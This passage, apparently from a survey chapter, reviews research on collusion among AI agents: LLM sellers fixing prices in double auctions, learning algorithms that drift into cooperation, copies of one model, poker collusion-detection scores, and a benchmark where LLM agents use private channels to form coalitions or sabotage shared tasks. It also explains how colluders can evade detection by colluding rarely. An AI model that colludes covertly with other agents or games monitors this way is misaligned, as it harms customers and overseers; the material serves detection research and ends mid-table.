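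### Sellers who can talk

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer bids at least as much as a seller asks. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in such a market. The sellers tended to collude more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude also varied between models and changed when the researchers put them under outside pressure, such as oversight or urgent demands from an authority. The market can run without messages, so we can learn more about collusion by comparing sellers with and without them than by only reading the messages.

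A forum report, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, gives examples of what such agents write. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds with the goal of maximising their own profit. They could send messages, but the prompt did not suggest coordinating. Some sellers proposed minimum prices or took turns making the best trades. Another language model, o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

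These scores measure what the agents wrote, not how much anyone lost. The report gives no competitive price to compare the trades with, and a seller who proposes a minimum price may still undercut it. The scores also depend on what o3 counted as collusion. It gave 9 out of 10 to a game in which Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they traded at 52. This could have shut out other sellers, but agreeing on a price is also a normal part of a sale.

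## When symmetric play looks cooperative and is not

Two learning programs can settle on mutual cooperation simply because they are alike, even if neither has any information about the other. In contrast, sellers that exchange messages or answer each other's price cuts are responding to one another.

### Two copies and a defector

Suppose a very simple learner plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It cooperates once, defects once, and then always plays the move with the higher average payoff so far. Its only inputs are its own moves and payoffs, so it cannot detect that there is another player. The table shows its play against a copy of itself and against a program that always defects.

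| Round | Against a copy | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates, earns 3 | Cooperates, earns 0 |
| 2 | Defects, earns 1 | Defects, earns 1 |
| 3 and later | Cooperates, earns 3 | Defects, earns 1 |

Against its copy, the learner earns only 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It never earns the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, because its copy defects in the same round. Cooperation therefore has the higher observed payoff, and both programs keep cooperating.

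Now suppose the defector replaces the copy after 100 rounds. The learner has cooperated 99 times by then, for an average of 3. Each further cooperation earns 0, so after k more rounds the average is 297/(99 + k). It takes 199 rounds to fall below 1, the average for defection, and the defector collects 5 points in each. In general, the learner keeps cooperating for about twice as long as it had cooperated before the switch. It finally defects because its average payoff from cooperating has dropped, and it would do the same if the drop had nothing to do with another player, so the defection isn't punishment.

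A subtler opponent could exploit the learner forever by defecting every second round. The learner's average score for cooperating would drift towards 1.5, which is still better than 1, so it would keep cooperating while the opponent averaged 4 points a round instead of 3.

### Why identical bandits cooperate

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, prove that this happens with a class of bandit learners, which track only how well each move has done. They explain it by how often the two learners make the same move at the same time, which they call synchronicity.

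Let m₁ be the share of a learner's cooperative rounds in which the other player also cooperated, and m₂ the share of its defecting rounds in which the other player also defected. With the payoffs above, its averages are

cooperation: 3m₁

defection: m₂ + 5(1 − m₂) = 5 − 4m₂,

so cooperation looks better when 3m₁ + 4m₂ > 5. If the moves always match, the left side is 7. If the players choose independently and the other player cooperates in a share p of rounds, then m₁ = p and m₂ = 1 − p, and the left side is 4 − p, which is always too small. Douglas and colleagues show that the same holds for any prisoner's dilemma: unless the two players' moves are positively correlated, neither learner's averages favour cooperation.

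Identical learners that never randomise are perfectly correlated and end up cooperating. Both start with an empty history, so they make the same first move. They then receive the same payoff, so their histories still match and they make the same second move, and so on. Once they have tried both moves, each has an average payoff of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and those averages never change.

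The learners can start with different moves by chance and still end up playing the same moves. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, a common family of bandit algorithms, add a bonus to each move's average payoff and pick the move with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner plays the move more often. The two moves are tied before the first round, so suppose each learner picks at random, and one cooperates and earns 0 while the other defects and earns 5. In the second round each tries its untested move, and the payoffs are reversed. Both learners now have the same record, an average of 0 for cooperation and 5 for defection, so they make the same moves from the third round on.

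Defection looks much better at this point, but from then on both learners always make the same move, earning 1 each when they defect and 3 each when they cooperate. After eight more defections and one more cooperation, cooperation has overtaken defection, with an average of 1.5 against 1.44. The bonus must be large enough to make the learners try cooperation again after it earned them nothing, but at these payoffs nearly every setting is.

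Learners don't have to be exact copies to end up cooperating. Douglas and colleagues simulated pairs of UCB learners with different exploration settings and randomly drawn payoffs, and 41.3% of about 73,000 pairs learned to cooperate. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% did. Tiny changes to the settings could switch the outcome from cooperation to competition, which makes it hard to predict from the algorithms alone.

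The researchers also tested a pricing game with 100 possible prices between 0 and 10 and a competitive price of 3. Two identical UCB learners settled on the maximum price. Adding random noise to demand lowered their prices, because it gave the learners different histories.

### What randomness changes

An ε-greedy learner makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise plays the move with the highest estimated payoff. If two such learners explore independently, each sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and so observes the payoff from defecting alone. Identical deterministic learners never observe this payoff because they always make the same move.

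If ε = 0.1 and both learners currently prefer cooperation, each moves at random in 10% of rounds and defects in half of those, so it cooperates in 95% of rounds. Cooperating then earns 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 on average, and defecting earns 5 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 4.80, so the learners come to prefer defection. Once both do, cooperating earns 0.15 and defecting earns 1.20, so they don't switch back. Douglas and colleagues prove that ε-greedy bandits with a constant ε never settle on cooperation, whatever the payoffs.

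Linked timing can correlate two programs' moves even when the moves are random. In one example, both programs cooperate with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones. Each program randomises independently in every round, but they share a clock, so their moves are correlated across rounds and cooperation looks better at some payoffs.

Results are mixed for learners that explore at first and stop later. If they choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the better move, the probability that both commit to cooperation falls exponentially with the length of the trial period. If exploration fades gradually instead, early competition can lead to later cooperation. Both learners soon find that defection has a higher average payoff and switch to it, but that average then falls towards 1. They now rarely cooperate, so the average payoff for cooperation stays near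 its early level. If exploration fades slowly, only about a quarter of a learner's early cooperative moves met with cooperation, for an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. This is less than 1, so the learners usually keep defecting. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4.5 instead of 3, the average would be about 1.13 and they would usually return to cooperation.

### Coupled estimates

Learners that never stop exploring can still cooperate most of the time if they give more weight to recent payoffs. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners that have no memory of past moves and estimate one value for each move. Each learner updates only the estimate for the move it has just made, at a fixed learning rate, so recent payoffs count for more.

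In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 2 dollars to keep or invest in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At g = 1.8, both earn 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor earns 1.8 and the other player 3.8. In simulations with ε = 0.1, the learners mostly defected when g was low. When g was high they mostly cooperated, but in irregular cycles:

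1. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns more than usual. Its estimate for defection slowly rises until it exceeds the one for cooperation.
2. One learner starts to defect regularly. Cooperating now pays the other badly, so its estimate for cooperation drops and it soon defects too.
3. With both defecting, the estimate for defection falls quickly. Neither learner cooperates often enough to find out how badly cooperation would pay now, so that estimate stays high.
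4. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it at almost the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza use the term "spontaneous coupling" for cases where learners explore independently but their estimates move together, because each learner's payoffs depend on both players' moves. A coupled learner may respond to a defection almost at once if its two estimates are close, so a single quick response does not prove that it is punishing the other player.

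To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random steps with a smooth average motion and assumed that both learners start with the same estimates. In this approximation, the cooperative outcome exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The threshold is about 18% at g = 1.2 and 67% at g = 1.8. Researchers usually set ε to 10% or less, which often isn't enough exploration to prevent coupling. Simulations without identical starting estimates were chaotic, but on average the learners cooperated about as often as the formula predicts.

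This seems to contradict the proof that ε-greedy bandits never settle on cooperation. The difference probably comes from how the learners average their results. The bandits use lifetime averages, so a new result changes the estimate for a rarely played move much more than the estimate for a common one. This compensates for playing the move less often, and both estimates adapt at about the same speed over time. With a fixed learning rate, the estimate for the rarely played move lags behind. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that uneven speeds of this kind can produce coupling, and that learners that update all their estimates equally fast learn to defect whenever defecting is always the better move.

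One way to equalise the speeds is to update both estimates after every round, using the payoff that the unplayed move would have earned. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a round of mutual cooperation then credits cooperation with 3 and defection with 5. A round of mutual defection credits cooperation with 0 and defection with 1. Defection gets the higher credit both times, even if the two learners' moves always match. But the learner has to know what the unplayed move would have earned, as a bidder does in a first-price auction that reveals the lowest winning bid.

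The same remedy works in a simple market where two firms with no costs choose between prices of 0.5 and 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that undercuts the other earns 1.25 and leaves it with nothing. Firms that update their estimate only for the price they charged can stay at 2 indefinitely, while firms that update their estimates for both prices learn to charge 0.5. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found this difference earlier in simulations with 100 prices, and Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem explains it.

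### Self-play that ends in Pavlov

Learners that can remember the previous round may learn a policy that reacts to the other player. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study Q-learners that learn Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects. So if one of two Pavlov players defects alone, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

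The proof requires both players to use a single shared table of estimates, which makes them the same learner. They must also remember exactly one round and begin by always defecting, and their estimates for cooperation must start out optimistic within certain limits. In the main example, mutual cooperation pays 3.6, mutual defection pays 2 and the discount factor is 0.6, so endless cooperation is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9 and endless defection 2/0.4 = 5. The starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 5 and 6.5, and the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 6.5 and 9.

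Without exploration, the players then go through three phases. At first both defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. When it drops below the optimistic estimate for cooperating, both start to cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls towards 6.5, the value of alternating forever. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, the players cooperate in every round.

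Bertrand and colleagues prove that players who explore reach Pavlov or the alternating policy with high probability if the learning rate and the exploration rate ε are small enough. In simulations with ε = 0.2, no runs ended in cooperation.

The players reach cooperation much as identical bandits do, by making matching moves and comparing only matching outcomes. In the version without exploration, nobody ever defects alone, so the players never learn how to respond to a lone defection. They would respond by defecting, but only because they started out defecting in every situation. A separate experiment with small neural networks gives better evidence that learners can acquire this response. Those networks first came to cooperate after a lone defection, and learned to defect only after about 6,000 training steps.

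Whether Pavlov deters defection depends on the payoffs. Defecting once gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so it is unprofitable only if

δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In Bertrand and colleagues' example, the right side is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, well below the discount factor of 0.6. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right side is 2/2 = 1, which no discount factor can exceed. Two Pavlov players would react to each other in that game, but too mildly to make defection unprofitable.

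### Genuine or spurious collusion

Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is a form of collusion. They say that someone who sees only the outcomes could not tell coupling from a cartel whose members use rewards and punishments but can't observe each other perfectly, and customers pay more in both cases.

Others call such collusion spurious because nothing deters a firm from deviating. Calvano and colleagues raised the question in the title of a 2023 article, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, and Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov made a similar objection in 2024. Bertrand and colleagues likewise treat cooperation that withstands deviations as the stronger form. Douglas and colleagues describe "seemingly collusive" behaviour and say they don't mean to imply that it is anticompetitive collusion.

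The two sides disagree partly about how long the high prices would last, since an owner who tested a lower price would find that undercutting is profitable. But an owner may have little reason to test one. Douglas and colleagues point out that, by the usual standards for a single learner in a stable environment, algorithms that eventually stop exploring at random outperform those that never stop. A small seller who picks a well-regarded textbook algorithm may therefore pick one prone to coupling.

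The cause of the high prices also determines which rules would bring them down. Some economists have proposed banning algorithms that base their prices on competitors' prices. This would prevent the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed in their simulations, but it wouldn't affect coupled learners, which don't use competitors' prices. It would help more to show these learners what other prices would have earned, or to stop competing sellers from using the same algorithm.

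Under the payoff definition, coupled sellers collude weakly, as unconditional cooperators do. But saying that the sellers cooperate with each other is misleading, because each would behave the same way towards a slot machine that paid out the same amounts.

### Copies of one language model

Two copies of a language model had the same training, so they are likely to make similar choices even if neither considers what the other will do. Given the same prompt, they assign the same probability to each move, so their moves match if the software always picks the most probable one.

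If the software picks moves at random according to those probabilities, the copies' moves are independent in any one situation but can still be correlated across situations. Suppose half of a set of prompts makes a model cooperate 90% of the time, and the other half 10%. Across all games, the second copy then makes the same move as the first 82% of the time, whether the first cooperates or defects. Cooperating therefore earns an average of 2.46 (3 × 0.82), and defecting earns 1.72 (0.82 + 5 × 0.18).

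Cooperation therefore seems to earn more, although within either half of the prompts a copy would earn more by defecting. With the cooperative prompts, for example, defecting would earn 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. The correlation comes entirely from the prompts. Researchers who pool results from many prompts could mistake it for a sign that the copies respond to each other, and a model trained on the pooled results could learn the same error. The high prices that Fish and colleagues found when GPT-4 set both firms' prices may be partly due to this kind of similarity.

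A model may also play differently if it believes its opponent is a copy of itself. Philosophers have long debated whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy because the copy will make the same choice. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how this belief affects language models in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a model got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed. Each model earned 16 points a round if both contributed everything, and 10 if both contributed nothing.

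GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model's prompt identified its opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself, by name. Some prompts also included an instruction to prioritise collective welfare or the model's own payoff. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when the prompt gave the opponent the model's own name.

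| Model | Both collective, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, using the model's own name made models told to be cooperative contribute less and models told to be selfish contribute more. (The increase comes from the paper's table, although one sentence in its text reports a decrease.) The belief that a copy will make the same choice can't explain both changes, since it should encourage contributions under either instruction.

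The effects were much smaller in the second study, and some changed direction. Long and Teplica had reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning before each move, and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round. Those reminders may have affected play in the first study, where Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them and in one game counted seven of them.

None of the models in these two studies actually played itself, so the results show the effect of a name, not how copies play together. Neither study tested a different model's name for the opponent, so some of the effect might come from having a named opponent at all, whether or not the model recognised the name as its own.

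### Four policies with the same record

Each policy in the table below can produce a long record of mutual cooperation when it plays a copy of itself, but the policies differ in what a partner could gain by defecting. The figures use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. A partner who always cooperates earns a discounted total of 30. A partner who deviates defects once and then returns to cooperation, immediately in most cases but after one round of mutual defection against Pavlov. The coupled learner is the simple one from the start of the section, after 100 rounds with its copy.

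| Policy | Response to a lone defection | Partner's total if it defects once | Partner's total if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | Keeps cooperating | 32.0 | 50.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects in the next round, then copies the partner | 29.3 | 14.0 |
| Pavlov | Defects in the next round, then cooperates if both defected | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| Coupled learner | Keeps cooperating until its average for cooperation falls below 1 | 32.0 | 50.0 |

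## Comparing outcomes across seats

Colluders usually win more than they would on their own, so an investigator might start with the agents that win the most. But agents can also win through skill, luck or a good seat, and colluders who play badly may still lose.

*Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei 2012), the master's thesis behind the poker study by Mazrooei and colleagues, measured what each seat is worth in a small version of Texas Hold'em. Three copies of an honest program played a million hands without changing seats. The copy that acted first lost 95 milli-big-blinds (mbb, thousandths of a big blind) per hand, the second lost 182 and the third won 276. When programs in the first two seats colluded, the third player still won about 260, so a ranking by winnings would have put the victim at the top.

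Luck is the bigger problem over short periods. In these matches, an agent's result on a single hand usually had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2,500 to 3,000 mbb. Even after 10,000 hands, luck alone can move an agent's average per hand by 50 mbb in either direction.

### Rotating seats and replaying deals

In most poker games the order of play moves round the table by one place after each hand, so all players get each position equally often.

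The gain from collusion also depends on the seats. The table shows a pair's combined winnings in Mazrooei's matches, in mbb per hand.

| The pair's seats | Without collusion | With collusion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | −276.4 | −259.8 | 16.6 |
| First and third | 181.7 | 282.8 | 101.1 |
| Second and third | 94.7 | 153.1 | 58.3 |
| Average | 0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The colluders gained six times as much in the first and third seats as in the first and second, so a test that used only the first two seats could easily miss the collusion. Rotating three agents through the seats covers only three of their six possible orders, because rotation never changes who sits on whose left. To cover the other three, the tester has to swap two of the agents and rotate again.

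Rotation does nothing about luck, since every hand brings new cards. A tester who controls the programs can remove much of the luck by dealing the same cards again with different agents in the seats. Duplicate bridge uses the same idea: several tables play the same deals, and a pair's score depends on how it did compared with other pairs that held the same cards. To test agents a and b, the tester plays a set of deals with both at the table, clears the programs' memory, and replays the deals with an honest agent in place of b. If σ is the standard deviation of a result on one hand, and ρ is the correlation between the two results on the same deal, the difference between the two averages over n deals has variance

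2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

With fresh cards, ρ is 0. If replaying raises it to 0.75, the tester needs a quarter as many hands. A poker site can't ask its customers to play old hands again, so it has to work with records of different deals.

### The same pair together and apart

Skill is harder to remove than luck. Agent a may win more when b is at the table because they collude, or because b is good at winning money from a third player. Two other agents of similar skill, c and d, can serve as a comparison. Let W(x, y) be the average combined winnings of x and y when they play at the same table, and calculate

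G = W(a, b) + W(c, d) − W(a, c) − W(b, d).

Each agent appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If each agent adds a fixed amount to a pair's winnings regardless of partner, those amounts cancel and G is 0. If a and b win extra only when paired with each other, G is that extra amount.

Mazrooei didn't use this formula, but the thesis lists the combined winnings of every pair of agents in the main poker experiment, which included strong and weak versions of each kind of agent. In the table, c is an honest agent, and d plays honestly unless it meets both colluders. Each accidental colluder always helps a neighbour, whoever that is. All figures are in mbb per hand.

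| Agents a and b | W(a, b) | W(c, d) | W(a, c) | W(b, d) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 86.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 36.6 | about 51 |
| Weak colluders | 24.0 | −14.2 | −16.8 | −16.2 | about 43 |
| Strong accidental colluders | 17.4 | 38.9 | 17.6 | 9.4 | about 29 |

The comparison reveals the weak colluders, which were hard to find from their winnings. Individually, they ranked eighth and ninth of 14 agents and lost money overall. As a pair, they won 24 mbb, which ranked only 11th of 91 pairs. But similar weak agents lost money together, and each colluder lost money without its partner.

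The figures for the deliberate colluders are slightly too high, probably by about 4 mbb, because in one of every 12 line-ups that count as "apart", the missing partner occupied the third seat. A positive G could also mean that c and d are colluding, so an investigator should repeat the calculation with other comparison agents. The accidental colluders show that a pair can do unusually well together without any arrangement.

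### The collusion table

Partners who always play together leave no results from apart to compare. Mazrooei and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how each agent's moves affect everyone else within the same game. They do this with a value function, which estimates how much each seat can expect to win from any point in the game. When an agent moves, the estimates change. The agent's impact on another is the sum of these changes over all its moves:

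C(j, k) = sum over k's moves of [V(j) after the move − V(j) before it],

where V(j) is the estimate for agent j's seat. Suppose A can expect to win 4 chips, while B and C can expect to lose 1 and 3. B raises, and the estimates change to 7, −2 and −5. The raise adds 3 to B's impact on A, −1 to its impact on itself and −2 to its impact on C. Changes caused by the cards go into a separate column for chance.

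The results form what the researchers call a collusion table. This is their example for a single hand:

| Effect on | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

C won the hand and A and B lost, but only because C had much better cards. A's moves helped B, B's moves helped A, and both players' moves hurt C. (The paper gives C's effect on A as +2, but it must be +1 for the row and column totals to add up.)

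The researchers turn the table into two scores for each pair. The Total Impact score adds up the effects of both agents' moves on the pair:

TI(A, B) = −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12.

In a zero-sum game each agent's column adds up to zero, so with three players the score for A and B is also the amount their moves took from C, which is 5 + 7 = 12. A and C score −10, and B and C score −14.

The Marginal Impact score compares how each agent treats its partner with how it treats everyone else:

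MI(A, B) = [8 − (−5)] + [13 − (−7)] = 13 + 20 = +33.

With more than three players, the formula subtracts the average impact on all the others. In a three-player zero-sum game, Marginal Impact always equals Total Impact plus whatever the two agents gave each other. For this pair, that is 12 + (8 + 13) = 33, while the other two pairs score −14 and −19. A pair can therefore score highly on Marginal Impact by passing chips back and forth, even if this takes little from anyone else.

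The scores depend heavily on the value function. Mazrooei first tried one that assumed everybody would call for the rest of the hand. In two test matches, it gave an innocent pair a higher Total Impact score than the colluders (456 against 401 in one match). Real players don't always call, so every raise or fold changed the estimates by a large amount, which hid the effect of collusion. A value function based on competent play worked much better. When three copies of an honest player played each other, no entry in its collusion table was larger than about 1.5 mbb, compared with up to 572 for the first function.

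### Which pairs stood out in poker

To test the scores, Mazrooei and colleagues used their colluding agents, which value a partner's winnings at 0.9 times their own. With a weight too close to 1, a colluder would have been almost indifferent to which of the two won a pot, so its play against its partner would have been nearly random. The thesis reports that a pair gained 58.7 mbb per hand with a weight of 0.9 and 53.1 with a weight of 0.99, so the paper's figure of 53 may be for the higher weight.

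The experiment had 14 agents, seven strong and seven weak. The weak ones sorted their starting cards into only five groups, so they played many different hands alike. Each set of seven contained:

- two colluders, which played honestly unless both were at the table
- an honest agent
- a defender, which switched to a counter-strategy when it met both colluders
- a paranoid agent, which always used the counter-strategy
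- two accidental colluders, one of which always helped the neighbour on its right and the other the neighbour on its left.

Every possible group of three played a million hands, 364 million in all. The researchers calculated both scores for all 91 pairs with two value functions, one based on the strong honest agent and the other on a medium-strength strategy that no agent used. The table gives the scores in mbb per hand, with each pair's rank in brackets.

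| Pair | Total Impact, strong basis | Marginal Impact, strong basis | Total Impact, medium basis | Marginal Impact, medium basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 (1) | 109.2 (2) | 89.0 (1) | 110.7 (2) |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 (2) | 45.4 (3) | 30.6 (4) | 41.7 (3) |
| Strong and weak accidental, both helping right | 37.5 (3) | 119.6 (1) | 34.8 (3) | 123.8 (1) |
| Strong accidental, left and right | 34.9 (4) | 22.0 (4) | 36.6 (2) | 35.3 (4) |
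| Fifth-ranked pair | 9.2 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 14.0 |

The same four pairs ranked highest every time, including both pairs of deliberate colluders. But the scores did not distinguish deliberate from accidental collusion. The 95% confidence interval was about ±15 mbb, so the small differences in Total Impact between the weak colluders and the accidental ones mean little.

The two agents that helped their right-hand neighbours came first on Marginal Impact because they gave each other a lot. The scores imply that they passed each other 82 mbb but lost about 45 themselves by doing so, and took only 37.5 from the third player. The strong colluders passed each other less than 9 mbb and took 100.6 from the third player, so a score that counted only what partners gave each other ranked them ninth. An investigator who looked only for chips moving between partners would probably have missed them.

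When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100,000 hands from each line-up, the same four pairs ranked highest. They point out that professional online players often play over 400,000 hands a year. But each pair appeared in 12 line-ups, so even the smaller test used 1.2 million hands per pair, far more than two professionals are likely to play against each other in a year.

The method also failed to find colluders who gained nothing. In another experiment, Mazrooei used even weaker agents, which could only distinguish good cards from bad. The colluders among them lost a combined 19 mbb per hand, and none of the scores identified them. They were trying to collude, but their attempts had almost no effect for the table to measure.

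### False alarms and the number of hands

Mazrooei and colleagues intended the scores for screening, with human experts investigating the highest-scoring pairs. How many innocent pairs reach the experts depends on the number of players. A site with 100 agents has

100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs.

If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs, it will flag about 50 out of 5,000. If one other pair is colluding and the test catches it, only about one in 50 flagged pairs is actually colluding.

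The investigator can reduce this problem by testing the flagged pairs again. The hands must be new, because a lucky streak in the old ones would produce the same false alarm again. A second test with the same error rate would leave an average of 0.5 innocent pairs flagged. Alternatively, the investigator can set a stricter threshold from the start. An error rate of about 0.02% would produce an average of one false alarm among 4,950 pairs. For normally distributed scores, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.54 standard errors above the average.

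A stricter threshold requires more hands. To detect an edge of d, the number of hands needed is roughly

n = [(z₁ + z₂)σ/d]²,

where z₁ is the threshold in standard errors and z₂ depends on how reliably the test should catch real colluders. For a 90% chance of catching them, z₂ is 1.28. Take d = 53 mbb for the pair's combined edge and σ = 2,800 mbb, which is typical of Mazrooei's matches. With a false-alarm rate of 1%,

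n = [(2.33 + 1.28) × 2,800/53]² ≈ 36,000 hands.

This assumes that the pair would break even without collusion, as identical agents do when they rotate. Otherwise the investigator must estimate the baseline too, which takes more hands:

| Comparison | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| With a known baseline, 1% false alarms | 36,000 |
| With a known baseline, one false alarm in 4,950 | 65,000 |
| Together and apart, fresh deals, 1% false alarms | 73,000 together and 73,000 apart |
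| Together and apart, replayed deals with ρ = 0.75, 1% false alarms | 18,000 together and 18,000 apart |
| G, from four pairs, 1% false alarms | 145,000 for each pair |

Colluders can make detection much harder by colluding less often. If they collude on one hand in ten, their average edge falls tenfold, to 5.3 mbb, and the number of hands needed to detect them rises a hundredfold, to 3.6 million in the simplest case. But they also gain less, so a strict threshold limits the harm even when no colluders are caught.

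### Opposing teams that spare each other

In many online games, players meet the same opponents only a few times. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) examines a game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Some opposing teams avoided fighting each other and joined forces against the rest so that they could finish first and second. The larger of two datasets covered 113,060 matches over three days. The pairs of opponents the researchers tracked had met an average of 4.6 times, far too few to measure how much they gained by playing together.

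The researchers instead used signs that two opponents had planned to meet. For each pair they recorded how close together the two landed at the start, how close their teams finished in the ranking, whether they had also played as teammates, and how many matches they shared, including consecutive ones. Opponents landed about 31,400 distance units apart on average, compared with about 1,900 for teammates.

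The researchers then used an algorithm called Isolation Forest to look for unusual pairs. It repeatedly picks one of these measures at random and splits the data at a random value. An unusual pair ends up alone after far fewer splits than a typical pair. The algorithm needs no examples of known colluders, which helped because the game's designers had identified fewer than 100.

The algorithm flagged 288 pairs in the larger dataset and 56 in the smaller one. The designers checked the 20 most unusual pairs in each. They judged that 14 were most likely colluding in the larger dataset and confirmed 16 in the smaller one. The result is useful to people who would otherwise depend on players' complaints, but the check was not independent of the algorithm, because the designers relied mainly on consecutive matches and repeated close finishes, which the algorithm had also used. The check also did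 not measure how many colluders the algorithm missed.

The algorithm also flagged some pairs that were unusual but not suspicious, because the opponents finished unusually far apart, which is the opposite of what colluding teams want. Close finishes can be misleading too. If 20 teams finish in random order, two particular teams have a 9/190 chance, or about 4.7%, of finishing next to each other in the top ten. Greige and colleagues calculate that the probability of this happening in three matches out of five is 0.00094. But the larger dataset had 347,890 pairs of opponents, so if each pair had met five times, about 330 would have done this by luck. The true number would probably be higher, since the game matches players of similar skill, and equally good teams tend to finish close together.

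### When the whole team shares one score

Agents that are supposed to work together have no opponents to beat, so the test needs a different baseline. *Colosseum* uses the best possible joint score on tasks such as sharing out software jobs or scheduling hospital patients, and defines "overall regret" as the shortfall from that score.

A coalition can also benefit its members without lowering the joint score much, for example by leaving the unpleasant jobs to others. The researchers therefore calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. They then define

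coalition advantage = average regret of outsiders − average regret of coalition members.

If the outsiders could each have earned 4 more points and the coalition members only 1 more, the coalition advantage is 3.

The hospital experiments show why both measures are necessary. The researchers told some agents, including the one in charge of shared supplies, to form a coalition. When they told the coalition to benefit itself discreetly, overall regret stayed close to normal, but the coalition usually had an advantage. When they told it to damage the joint result at any cost, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coalition also hurt itself, so a test based only on coalition advantage could have missed the sabotage.

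Coalition advantage can miss harm because it treats the other agents' choices as fixed. Suppose two colluders claim the best jobs and an outsider takes the best one left. The outsider would incur a penalty for duplicating someone's work if it switched jobs, so its regret is 0, even though the colluders left it with a worse job.

The researchers also tested whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without suggesting any use for it, and compared the results with runs that had no private channel. Another language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the scores were on average 0.51 higher when the private channel was available, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

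The evidence from actions was much weaker. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is consistent with no effect. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant rise of 2.18 when the researchers ran it 50 times, but they chose it for this longer test because it had done well for its coalition in the first one, and they describe the result as exploratory. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate honestly, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of secrecy.

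*Colosseum* uses "collusion on paper" to describe agents that plan to collude in their messages but often don't follow through. In one test, two of six copies of Kimi-K2 were told to collude over software jobs but gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose first. Better choices were apparently available, but the colluders didn't take them. A monitor would have needed the messages to detect the attempt and the results to judge its harm.

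These tests also assume that the investigator knows which agents belong to the coalition. Six agents can form 56 different coalitions of two to five members, including 15 pairs. An investigator who tested them all and reported the one with the largest advantage would face the same false-alarm problem as a poker site.

### When every seat colludes

Comparing outcomes across seats can reveal collusion only if some agents behave differently from others. It fails if all the agents in the game collude equally against someone outside it, such as a customer.

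Suppose identical sellers meet in markets of three. Each earns 20 a round if all three compete and 30 if they all keep prices high. With high prices, every pair earns 60, so

G = 60 + 60 − 60 − 60 = 0.

If they compete, every pair earns 40 and G is again 0. Rotating the sellers doesn't help, because each seat earns the same as before.

A collusion table has the same weakness. Suppose each seller's high price raises each rival's profit by 4, costs the seller itself 1 and costs customers 10. The table for the three sellers is:

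| Effect on | A's price | B's price | C's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +4 | +4 |
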